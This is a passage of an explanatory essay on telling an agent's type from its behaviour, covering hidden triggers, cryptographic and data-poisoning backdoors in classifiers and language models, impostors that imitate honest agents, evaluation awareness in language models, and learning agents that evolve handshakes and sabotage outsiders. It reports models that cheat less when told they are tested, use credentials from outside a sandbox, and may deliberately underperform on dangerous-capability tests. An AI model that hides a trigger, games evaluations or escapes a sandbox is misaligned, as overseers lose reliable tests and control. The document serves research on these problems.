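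Some types are even harder to separate safely. In the example from Albrecht and colleagues, each defection has a 10% or a 50% chance of making the partner defect forever, depending on the partner's type. Each unpunished defection multiplies the odds that the partner is the more patient type by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Starting from even odds, the agent needs eight unpunished defections to reach 99 to 1, and even the patient type has only a 43% chance of tolerating that many.

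One probe can also rule out another. According to *Empirical logic of finite automata*, Edward Moore was the first to point out that in some machines, checking one statement makes it impossible to check another. This can happen even if the observer knows the machine's complete design but not its starting state. Similarly, an agent that defects in round one can never learn how the same partner would have reacted to a first defection in round fifty.

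If the agent had several copies of its partner, it could try a different probe on each. This is possible in principle when the partner is software, but it would be a test, and some AI systems behave differently in tests.

### Hidden triggers

In 1956 Moore also proved a more general limit. As *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) states it, a finite number of observations of a black box can't determine its machine table, the list of everything it would do in response to every input. The proof is that, for any finite record, you can design a larger machine that reproduces the record exactly and then does something else. For example, after 10,000 honest deliveries, the supplier could be running a program that always delivers or one that keeps the money for order 10,001 without delivering.

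Taken alone, this is the familiar problem that past behavior never guarantees future behavior. Moore's limit disappears if the observer can restart the machine and knows that it is deterministic and has at most n internal states. The observer can then identify the machine by trying every sequence of 2n − 1 inputs. Tit for Tat and grim trigger each need two states, so eight sequences of three moves are enough to identify any machine of that size.

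However, the number of sequences grows very quickly. Suppose an agent accepts N different inputs and behaves normally until it receives one particular sequence of k of them, like a combination lock. An observer may have to try all Nᵏ sequences, because every wrong one gets the same response and gives no hint about the right one. With ten products and a code of six orders, there are a million possible codes. If the agent always checks the latest six orders, the retailer can test overlapping codes, but it still needs up to 1,000,005 orders, which would take about 2,700 years at one order a day.

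The lock needs only seven states, one for each number of correct orders so far, from zero to six. Adding another order to the code requires one more state and makes the search ten times as long.

If the retailer tests 3,000 orders picked at random from those it normally places and all go well, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such orders would go badly. But that confidence doesn't extend to orders from someone who knows the code.

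### Triggers that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues used cryptography to make searching for a backdoor in a classifier hopeless. A classifier is a trained program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. A backdoor is a hidden rule that lets anyone who knows it change the classifier's answer.

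Their first construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them:

1. A malicious trainer takes an ordinary classifier and adds a signature check.
2. The check looks for a valid signature in unimportant details of the input, such as the last digits of its numbers.
3. If it finds one, the program changes its answer. Otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer.

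A tester who found an input on which the two programs disagree would have forged a signature. If nobody can forge signatures efficiently, no efficient tester who only submits inputs can tell the programs apart.

An inspector who could read the program might notice the signature check. The second construction is designed to hide the backdoor even from that inspector. It applies to training methods that learn from randomly generated features of the data, and the trainer tampers only with the random choices. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an efficient inspector can't detect the backdoor even with the architecture, the weights (the numbers that training sets) and the training data. The result doesn't show that every kind of neural network can hide a backdoor this well.

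An attacker who doesn't control the training often plants a trigger by poisoning the training data with labelled examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that such a trigger can't be both easy to plant and impossible to reconstruct. The model has to learn the trigger from the poisoned examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a program that also recognises the trigger.

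Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the reconstruction improved together as the number of examples increased. When the trigger was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

This result is consistent with that of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose trainer plants the backdoor through the randomness or the program itself. This result assumes that the defender can inspect the model and already has examples of inputs that set off the trigger, perhaps from an earlier attack. The retailer can't inspect the supplier's agent, and it may not see such an input until the theft.

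### Impostors with a reason to behave

A cheat can go undetected without a hidden trigger if good behaviour currently suits it. Economists call it pooling when different types choose the same action, so that an observer can't tell them apart by that action.

Suppose an honest supplier always delivers honestly, while a cheat does so with probability m on each order. Each honest delivery then multiplies the odds that the supplier is honest by 1/m. If m is one-half, seven honest deliveries multiply the odds by 128. If m is 1, no number of deliveries changes them.

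Whether a cheat keeps imitating honest agents depends on how much it can steal. With the usual payoffs and a 90% chance of another round, a cheat that gets caught loses 2 points in each of the about nine rounds that would have followed, or 18 points in total. Cheating on an order s times the usual size gains it 2s points. It will therefore deliver orders up to nine times the usual size and steal anything larger, so a hundred ordinary deliveries are no evidence that an agent will deliver an order ten times as large.

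The retailer could keep all its orders below that limit, and then it wouldn't need to know the supplier's type. But the limit works only if the cheat expects the relationship to last, because a supplier that plans to close tomorrow would steal an order of any size.

Imitation can also become too costly to sustain. Suppose a fraud has no stock of its own and loses 1 point on every honest delivery. It hopes to steal 20 points once the retailer trusts it, but after each delivery there is a 10% chance that the relationship ends. If the retailer requires n deliveries first, the fraud expects to gain

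20 × 0.9ⁿ − 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The fraud would make an overall profit if the trial period lasted ten deliveries but a loss if it lasted eleven, so a trial period of eleven deliveries would deter it. No trial period would deter a fraud that profited from honest deliveries, because it would never lose money by waiting to cheat.

*The Resistance: Avalon*, a board game with hidden teams, forces impostors to stop imitating loyal players. In the five-player version, three players are loyal and two are spies who know each other. The group sends small teams on up to five missions, and each team member secretly plays a success or a failure card. Loyal players must play success, and one failure card ruins a mission.

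A loyal player starts with six possible pairs of spies among the other four players. If two of the others go on a mission and it fails, at least one of them must be a spy, but this rules out only one pair. A successful mission rules out none, since spies can play success too. However, the spies lose their main way of winning after three successful missions, so they can safely let only two succeed.

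One loyal player, Merlin, knows who the spies are but must hide it, because the spies can still win at the end by identifying Merlin. Merlin therefore has to play like someone who knows less. This is also pooling, but here the imitator is on the honest side.

In 2019 Jack Serrino and colleagues presented DeepRole, a program that combined deductions like these with learned estimates of how players in each role would act. It outperformed human players in five-player Avalon, both as a teammate and as an opponent. Players can evidently learn a lot from behaviour when impostors must act against the group within a few rounds, but a dishonest supplier usually has no such deadline.

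### Types that change

Evidence about an agent goes out of date if the agent can change. Suppose a supplier's agent is either reliable (on time 90% of the time) or careless (60%), and before each delivery there is a 10% chance that its owner switches it to the other type.

An on-time delivery still multiplies the odds of reliability by 1.5, but the possibility of a switch then pulls them back towards even. The two effects balance when the odds are about 4.8 to 1, so a retailer that starts with even odds can't become more than 83% sure that the supplier is currently reliable, however many deliveries in a row arrive on time. If the chance of a switch is only 1%, the limit is 98%, still below the 99% (odds of 99 to 1) used earlier.

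An agent that learns from its partner raises a different problem, because the partner's predictions can affect what the agent does. Suppose Alice and Bob each show heads or tails, and Alice wins if the coins match while Bob wins if they differ. If Alice thinks Bob will show heads with probability 60%, she should show heads. But if Bob predicts this, he is certain to show tails, so Alice's 60% estimate was wrong.

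They can avoid this problem only if each predicts exactly 50%. Alice then doesn't care which side she shows, so she has no reason to choose evenly between them, as Bob expects her to. Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) ruled out even this solution by giving each player slightly different payoffs that the other didn't know. In this version, rational players almost never find both sides exactly equally good, so they keep choosing definite moves. Foster and Young proved that, whatever learning rules the players use, some of their predictions stay badly wrong a positive fraction of the time.

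John Nachbar found a limit on players' ability to predict correctly while playing optimally, and it has a related cause. Even if players prepare for a wide range of opponents, one player's best reply to that range can be a policy the other player hasn't prepared for.

These results apply only to some games. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each rational player correctly predicts that the other will defect. They matter more when agents try to outguess each other, as a buyer and a seller might when each has a secret price limit.

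### AI systems that recognise tests

A test of an AI system is useful only if the system behaves in the test roughly as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that uses this ability to behave differently in tests is like an agent with a hidden trigger whose trigger is the absence of a test. The tester can't reproduce that trigger unless the test is realistic enough for the model to mistake it for real use.

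*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. The models read 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and answered questions about which was which. Their AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model scored highest.

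These scores probably overstate how often models detect a test without being asked, since the researchers asked directly. They could instead be too low if a model conceals that it has detected a test. The choice of transcripts also affects the scores, because all the judges in one comparison rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models studied, a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable.

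Models from several developers show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. According to OpenAI's system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

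### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model could recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. One way to check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two of Anthropic's models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With this line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

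Anthropic's researchers have looked for the same effect inside the models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's system card for Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge model linked internal signs of test recognition to a concrete choice that Mythos 5.2 made. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair because without the direction nobody can tell whether the audit's results were too favorable to the model or too harsh.

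Good results are also harder to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in tests that mostly required breaking out of a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. It also reports that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The lower rate may reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

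For an earlier model, Anthropic could partly separate good behavior that came from alignment from good behavior that came from recognizing a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how researchers suppressed the internal features they associated with fake or suspicious situations. The model then misbehaved more often in some cases, but it was still at least as well aligned as its predecessors, so test recognition seems to explain only part of its improvement.

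Models can also be less cautious in tests than in real use. OpenAI's researchers found that six models all respected warnings less often in a test than in similar cases of real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning included a statement that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

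A model's guess about the test's purpose seems to have affected its performance. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, perhaps because it took the warnings for an attack. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

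Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of real cases, recognises 80% of tests, and never cheats when it recognises one. It will cheat in 2% of tests, the same rate as an agent that cheats 2% of the time everywhere. A tester who knew the 80% figure and the direction of the effect could correct for it, but in practice the direction varies and nobody knows the figure precisely. According to Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities.

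OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models.

### Making the test look real

Developers can try to remove the clues that give a test away. In *predicting llm safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI's researchers report that models suspected a test about as rarely in simulated deployment as in real use, but more often in traditional tests. The simulation also helped predict how often models would misbehave after release. However, OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can still reveal a simulation, and that newer models are better at spotting these inconsistencies.

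A verifier can also watch an agent in real use, where there is no test to recognise. The retailer can judge the supplier on real orders, but then any cheating causes a real loss. Rare failures may also take a long time to appear, and some would do too much damage for anyone to wait for them. OpenAI therefore also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. This search can find bad responses that would rarely appear in ordinary use, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

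### When is behaviour enough?

An observer can determine an agent's type from its behaviour, to within a known error, if the observer has a limited list of possible types that includes the true one, can reach situations in which those types behave differently, can rely on the agent's type staying the same, and can tolerate an occasional mistake.

Suppose a marketplace allows only five published versions of a supplier program and doesn't let owners change versions during a contract. The retailer accepts a version once the supplier's record is at least 400 times as probable under that version as under each of the other four. The chance of accepting a wrong version is then at most 4 × 1/400, or 1%. If each wrong version is as easy to rule out as the careless supplier was, the retailer needs about 27 deliveries or slightly more.

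If two versions of a program differ only in how they treat cancelled orders, the retailer will have to cancel a few to tell them apart. It should do this only if knowing the version would change how it trades and the cancellations won't end the relationship. If the marketplace updates the programs, the retailer needs new evidence.

The retailer can tolerate more error when the possible loss is smaller. If it is 99% sure that a supplier is honest and would gain 10 points from an honest one, trading is worthwhile as long as it could lose less than 990 points to a cheat. A safe fallback strategy, like the one members of a socially intelligent class use, can help keep the loss below that limit.

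The retailer can measure delivery rates and cancel orders by itself, but it cannot learn from observation alone that only five versions exist. For that it needs another source, such as evidence about which program the supplier is running.

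## Do learning agents develop handshakes without being taught?

Learning agents can develop a handshake that nobody designed if their training rewards them for doing badly with outsiders. The researchers who discovered this wanted agents that could work with unfamiliar partners, and the handshakes made this harder.

### Why train agents that can't work together?

Researchers usually train cooperative teams through self-play, which pairs an agent with its training partner or a copy of itself. The pair can settle on any convention that works. In the soup-cooking game Overcooked, an agent might learn to expect onions from the right and respond badly when a human partner brings them from the left.

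Cross-play pairs agents that trained separately. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, trained teams for a predator-prey game and for battles in the video game StarCraft II, running each of five learning algorithms several times with different random seeds. Agents from different runs of the same algorithm generally scored lower together than agents that had trained together. The researchers chose tasks where this difference was significant and excluded at least four others, so the result shows that a new seed can produce an incompatible convention but not how often this happens.

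Agents trained by different algorithms also had trouble working together. In a battle of five soldiers against six, most teams scored about 17 to 19 points out of 20 on their own, but only 9 to 12 when mixed with agents trained by another algorithm. With ten soldiers against eleven, mixed teams still scored at least 16.

Researchers can prepare an agent to work with unfamiliar partners by training a set of partners with different conventions, then training the agent to work with all of them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that training with diverse teammates made an AI model better at working with unfamiliar AI partners in the card game Hanabi.

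Changing the random seed may not produce enough variety, because agents tend to find the easiest convention each time. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) illustrates this with a game called Blind Bandits, in which two players each choose left or right several times without seeing each other's choices. One convention only requires the first player to start with left and the second to end with left, so players choosing at random follow it in a quarter of games. The other requires one exact sequence of choices, which random players produce in 1 game out of 64 if each makes three choices. Agents trained in the ordinary way typically learn the first convention.

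Rewarding agents for choosing different actions doesn't solve this, because they can act differently while following the same easy convention. For example, two cooks can take different routes to the same pot and still work together well.

Sarkar and colleagues instead reward a new agent for succeeding in self-play and failing in cross-play. Its training score is its self-play score minus a weight α times its cross-play score with the most compatible earlier agent. In Blind Bandits with α = 1, another version of the easy convention gets a training score of zero, because it does as well with the earlier agent as with itself. The harder convention keeps its full score, and the new agent consistently learned it in ten runs.

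### How the reward produces a handshake

Players in Blind Bandits can't recognise each other because they can't see each other's moves. In most games, players can see each other's moves, and this gives a new agent an easier way to fail in cross-play.

Suppose the first pair of cooks makes 10 dishes per game, and α is 1. The table compares three pairs that training might produce next.

| New pair | Dishes with itself | Dishes with the first pair | Training score |
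|---|---|---|---|
| Same convention | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Different division of work | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Same convention plus a handshake | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The pair with the handshake gets the highest training score. Sarkar and colleagues describe how such a handshake could work:

1. One cook puts a plate in an odd place, which wastes a little time but does no other harm.
2. It watches the other cook. Its own partner would pick up the plate, while an outsider would keep fetching onions.
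3. If the plate is gone, it infers that it is with its own partner and cooks normally.
4. If the plate is still there, it sabotages the game, for example by doing nothing until the end.

The sabotage doesn't reduce the self-play score, because an unanswered handshake never occurs in self-play. The two pairs cook in almost the same way, but they do well separately and badly together because one of them requires a handshake. A researcher who looks only at the scores may wrongly conclude that the pairs have different cooking conventions.

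Handshakes that evolved in the Prisoner's Dilemma protected members from strangers. Here, sabotage lowers both players' scores in the game, and only the training reward makes it worthwhile.

In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and have to help each other play cards in the right order. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) found that when training rewarded high scores in self-play and penalised them in cross-play, agents learned to tell which of the two they were in. In cross-play they deliberately played unplayable cards, and a few such mistakes end the game.

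### Hiding the partner's identity during training

Cui and colleagues' remedy is to make the past useless for identifying the partner. Their method, ADVERSITY, trains a new agent to differ from an existing one, which they call the repulser. Each training update works like this:

1. The new agent chooses a move based on what it has seen.
2. The program picks a partner at random, either the repulser or a copy of the new agent. If it picks the repulser, points count against the new agent.
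3. It deals imaginary hidden cards that fit what the agent has seen. If the partner is the repulser, it assumes that the repulser made all the earlier moves.
4. It works out the result of the agent's move and the partner's reply with these cards, and updates the agent.

The program picks the partner again for every move, so the same history can precede either partner. The agent therefore can't tell when training would reward sabotage.

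Even if the partner is a copy of the current agent, the program first treats earlier moves as if a random player had made them. In later stages of training, it treats them as if the agent from the previous stage had made them. Otherwise, if one player happened to make a certain move whenever its partner had a playable card, the partner could learn to treat that move as a signal, and the agents would turn an accident into a code.

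ADVERSITY needs a game with turns and public moves, and a simulator that can deal the imaginary cards. Sarkar and colleagues point out that it wouldn't work in Overcooked, where both players see everything, so there is nothing hidden to deal again.

They propose mixed play for such games:

1. The program picks a random moment in the game.
2. Until that moment, it chooses at random, for each player and each step, whether the new agent or the earlier one makes the move. The new agent doesn't train on this part.
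3. After that moment, the new agent controls both players and trains to get as many points as possible.

A period of self-play can now follow an ignored plate, and an agent that responds to the ignored plate with sabotage loses points during that period. The full method, CoMeDi, adds β times the mixed-play score to the training score.

We can work out roughly how large β has to be. Suppose sabotage in a certain situation lowers the final score by v points with either partner. If the situation comes up in a fraction p of cross-play games and a fraction q of mixed-play games, sabotage adds αpv to the training score and subtracts βqv. Sabotage stops paying when

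βq > αp.

With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the situation has to come up more than half as often in mixed play as in cross-play.

Sarkar and colleagues tested different values of β in a game called Balance Beam. Two players start at random places on a line of five. They move at the same time, one or two places left or right, and do this twice. After each move, they earn a point if they are on the same place, and otherwise lose a fifth of a point for each place between them. Stepping off the line ends the game with a larger penalty. A perfect score is 2.

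| β | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Perfect cross-play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed play, players stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games, a move no sensible convention would require. The new agent also scored less than 2 in self-play, which the researchers take as a sign that it was giving up points to perform a handshake.

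At β = 0.5, the new agent had a different convention from the first. The first agent scored 1.37 with a hand-written partner that prefers to move right, but 0.38 with one that prefers to move left. The new agent scored 0.13 and 1.38 with the same two partners.

Too much mixed play makes agents less diverse. At β = 1, the new agent followed the same path as the first one in 24% of games. Researchers therefore have to tune β for each game. Training also has to simulate extra games.

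Mixed play also fails if agents can signal without penalty. They could repeat the handshake at every step, including after the switch to self-play, and sabotage the game whenever their partner didn't answer it. Sarkar and colleagues suggest removing unnecessary signals or penalizing them.

An agent with a long memory might get around mixed play too. If the two agents always chose different moves, the chance that ten mixed steps would look exactly like cross-play would be 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. The agent could learn to wait for a long, consistent history before sabotaging.

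### How well did the agents work with people?

For the human study, Sarkar and colleagues trained sets of eight Overcooked agents in three ways: by rewarding different actions, by penalising only cross-play, and with CoMeDi. They then trained one agent on each set to imitate its members while also playing well with itself. A fourth agent trained only in self-play.

Twenty-five people recruited online played two 40-second rounds with each agent in each of two kitchens. The table shows the average scores.

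| Agent | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Different actions | 3.36 | 2.24 |
| Cross-play penalty | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |

CoMeDi even outscored an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 in Coordination Ring. That comparison is less certain because the expert played with only eight people, all from a separate group that took part in person.

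People did follow different conventions. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 participants mostly matched the first of CoMeDi's eight conventions, three the eighth and two the third. Nobody stuck to a single convention throughout. One participant complained that the agent sometimes broke an established flow, which the researchers attributed to its lack of memory.

The last two agents in the table differ only in whether mixed play was used, so the study is good evidence that mixed play produces a more useful training set. CoMeDi also outscored the agent trained with the cross-play penalty in eight of ten cases when tested with two kinds of artificial partner in five kitchens. But these results don't show that mixed play removed the sabotage, because the agent that people played with had imitated the members of each set only in self-play, where sabotage doesn't occur.

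### Handshake or mismatch?

A low cross-play score can come from sabotage or from mismatched conventions. Wang and colleagues' teams were not rewarded for failing with outsiders, so mismatched conventions probably explain why they scored low when paired with each other. In Blind Bandits, a mismatch is the only possible explanation because players can't see each other's moves.

Researchers can check for sabotage by looking for actions that no convention would call for, such as stepping off the line in Balance Beam. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues used this approach on CoMeDi and found that its agents still sabotaged games. In Cramped Room, the agents scored 220 in self-play but 2 in cross-play, where they blocked the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish.

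The researchers also added a harmful square to a game in which two players earn points by collecting coins of the same colour. Both players lost 0.1 points for every step either spent on the square. CoMeDi agents learned to take large losses in cross-play by standing on the square, although no convention requires using it.

Lauffer and colleagues' own method requires every agent's policy to be the best reply to at least one possible partner. A cook may expect onions from the left, because some partners bring them from there, but it may not ruin every dish. The method enforces this by training each agent only to maximise its score with a special partner, the manipulator. The manipulator chooses its behaviour so that the agent learns a convention that works badly with the other agents.

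Agents trained this way scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play in Cramped Room. In the coin game, they started by collecting different colours but then adapted to the mismatch and earned part of the reward, as agents with truly different conventions should. Lauffer and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and a different β might have improved CoMeDi's results. Even so, their experiment shows that a cross-play score of 2 in Cramped Room is poor evidence of different conventions.

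A more direct test would have an outsider copy the agent's opening moves and then return to its own way of playing. If the score recovers, the agent was checking for a handshake. If it stays low, the two players' conventions probably don't match.

### Finding out which conventions a partner knows

Even an honest partner's behaviour may not reveal everything it can do. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train agents to find out whether a partner could switch to a better convention. Agents trained only with inflexible partners learn to follow whatever convention the partner starts with. ConventionPlay therefore has three stages:

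1. It trains many agents in ordinary self-play and sorts them into conventions by their cross-play scores.
2. It trains a second group of agents, each of which can adapt to some of the conventions but not all.
3. It trains the final agent with partners from both groups.

One partner in the tests keeps playing its default action until it sees another action it knows, then copies that action for the rest of the game. An agent that follows the default never discovers the alternative.

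Suppose the default earns 1 point a round for 20 rounds, and a better action would earn 2. The agent can try the better action for two rounds and go back if its partner doesn't copy it. This plan earns 38 points if the partner can switch and 18 if it can't, compared with 20 for never trying. The agent should try if the chance that the partner can switch is above 10%.

Sriraman and colleagues tested their agents in three games: choosing matching actions, meeting at a landmark and building an object together. The table shows the results when every convention had a different value. Scores are rescaled so that 100 is the maximum the game allows, though many partners couldn't reach that maximum. The rival column gives the best score in each case from seven other versions of existing methods.

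| Game and partner | ConventionPlay | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, fixed partner | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Matching, adaptable partner | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Landmark, fixed partner | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Landmark, adaptable partner | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Building, fixed partner | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| Building, adaptable partner | 53.7 | 14.5 |

ConventionPlay had its biggest advantage in the building game with adaptable partners, where agents trained by other methods often waited for each other to commit.

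Probing loses points when the partner can't adapt. With a partner fixed on the worst convention in the matching game, ConventionPlay probed for three to six rounds, while most rivals settled within one to three. The researchers report a loss of up to 5% against fixed partners. The loss was larger in a version of the building game where only some conventions were better than others. ConventionPlay scored 74.3 in that version, and the best rival scored 81.3.

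Sorting agents by their cross-play scores works reasonably well here because the first group trained in ordinary self-play, which gave them no incentive to sabotage outsiders. If those agents had learned handshakes, the program could have counted each one as a separate convention.

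## Can language-model agents tell what kind of model they face?

Language-model agents may be able to recognise each other without a handshake, because different models write and reason differently. Many agents run on models from the same few families, such as GPT or Claude. If the retailer's agent could identify which family the supplier's agent runs on, it might learn something about how that agent behaves.

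Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, call this ability interlocutor awareness. They tested nine models from five families: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. One model, the target, answered 100 questions from each of six datasets covering mathematics, code, news summaries, chat, elections and moral dilemmas. A second model, the identifier, read one question and its answer, then either chose the target's family from a list or chose "Cannot Identify". The prompt told the identifier what to look for, such as how the answer broke a problem into steps.

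The researchers conclude that models reliably identify members of their own family, with many scoring above 90%, but struggle with other families.

### Do models recognise their family or just name it?

A model that always answered with its own family's name would score 100% on its own family without recognising anything. The F1 score exposes this habit because it combines two figures. For GPT, recall is the share of GPT's answers that the identifier attributes to GPT, and precision is the share of its "GPT" verdicts that are correct:

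F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On mathematics, GPT models identified their own family with an F1 score of only 0.37. Two of the nine targets were GPT models, so a program that labelled every answer "GPT" would have a recall of 1, a precision of 2/9 and an F1 score of 4/11, or about 0.36. If the GPT models did attribute 90% of their family's answers correctly, a score of 0.37 would mean they also attributed about 85% of other families' answers to GPT.

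Choi and colleagues tested two GPT and two Claude models. The next table compares the models' F1 scores with those of programs that always give the same answer.

| Identifier | GPT | Claude | DeepSeek | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Always says "GPT" | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude models | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Always says "Claude" | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

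The GPT models did no better than the program that always answers "GPT", so their high accuracy on their own family probably only reflects a tendency to give that answer. The Claude models could tell some families apart, but they recognised GPT about as well as they recognised Claude.

The researchers repeated the check with the options in random order and got almost the same scores. This shows that the models weren't favouring a particular letter. The researchers also take it as evidence of real recognition, which it isn't, because a model that favours the name "GPT" will pick it wherever it is on the list.

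One of their examples shows how such a habit can look like reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had summarised a news story, and Llama 3.3 attributed the summary to Llama because it was concise, formal and clear, traits that would fit almost any model. DeepSeek R1 correctly named Claude, citing phrases such as "The document notes that".

Four of the Claude scores also appear in another of the paper's tables as the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone on code, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. When tested alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had to name the exact model, and it was right between 0% and 26% of the time. The paper reports that it chose the correct size range for Claude 3.5 Haiku 75% of the time, but lists Haiku's size as unknown, so it is unclear what counted as correct.

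### Are older models easier to recognise?

Identifiers named the correct family 33.8% of the time for models released before the identifier's training data ended, and 14.9% of the time for newer models. Random guessing among the five families would be right 20% of the time. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since an identifier's training data may include text written by older models.

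That is plausible, but the two groups also had different identifiers. The Llama models' and GPT-4o-mini's training data ends in 2023, before any of the nine models came out, so they never judged a familiar target. Going by the dates in the paper, a Claude or DeepSeek model was the identifier in nearly all the familiar pairs, and these two families were the best at recognising others in general. A fairer test would compare the same identifier's results on older and newer models from the same family.

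The researchers also let the identifier chat with its target for up to three turns, without asking directly what the target was. Most identifiers improved with more turns, though GPT and Claude models didn't improve consistently. Some of these results count a success if any of up to ten attempts is correct. An identifier that picks one of six families at random would succeed about 84% of the time with ten attempts, since 1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84. The retailer has to act on a single answer, so only the accuracy of one attempt matters to it.

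### What do models go by when they claim a text?

Earlier studies of self-recognition disagreed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to recognize their own text and became very good at it with further training. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability, and the models they tested instead chose the answer they thought was best.

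A larger study, *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026), supports this second explanation. It tested between 13 and 21 models and found that they tend to claim text they judge to be better as their own. Suppose two models each choose which of two texts is their own, and the first model's text is better 80% of the time. If both always claim the better text, the first model is right 80% of the time and the second only 20%. Their average is 50%, the same as guessing, but someone who tested only the first model would think it could recognise itself.

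Accuracy also depended heavily on the task and on how the researchers presented the text, for example whether the model judged one text or a pair, and whether the text appeared as the user's words or the model's own. Training a model to do better in one format sometimes helped in others. This training could also make the model favour its own answers when judging answers.

Scores also depend on the share of test texts that the model wrote itself. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), each of ten models judged sets of 1,000 texts, 100 of which it had written. Always denying authorship would give 90% accuracy, while always claiming it would give 10% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.18. The study therefore reports both accuracy and F1.

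A model may also carry internal signs of recognition that don't show in its answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. The entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ p ln p,

measures how uncertain the model is. It is 0 if the model is sure of the next token and about 0.69 nats, the unit used here, if two tokens are equally likely. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared five models on the same 20 prompts and found that each had lower entropy when processing its own answers than when processing any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token in models with about 70 billion.

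But the models were reading text in the position reserved for their own replies. A trading partner's message arrives in a different position, which might weaken the effect. Low entropy alone also isn't enough to identify a model's own text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had very low entropy on famous passages it had memorised, such as Shakespeare, yet almost never claimed to have written them.

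### The same model with another voice

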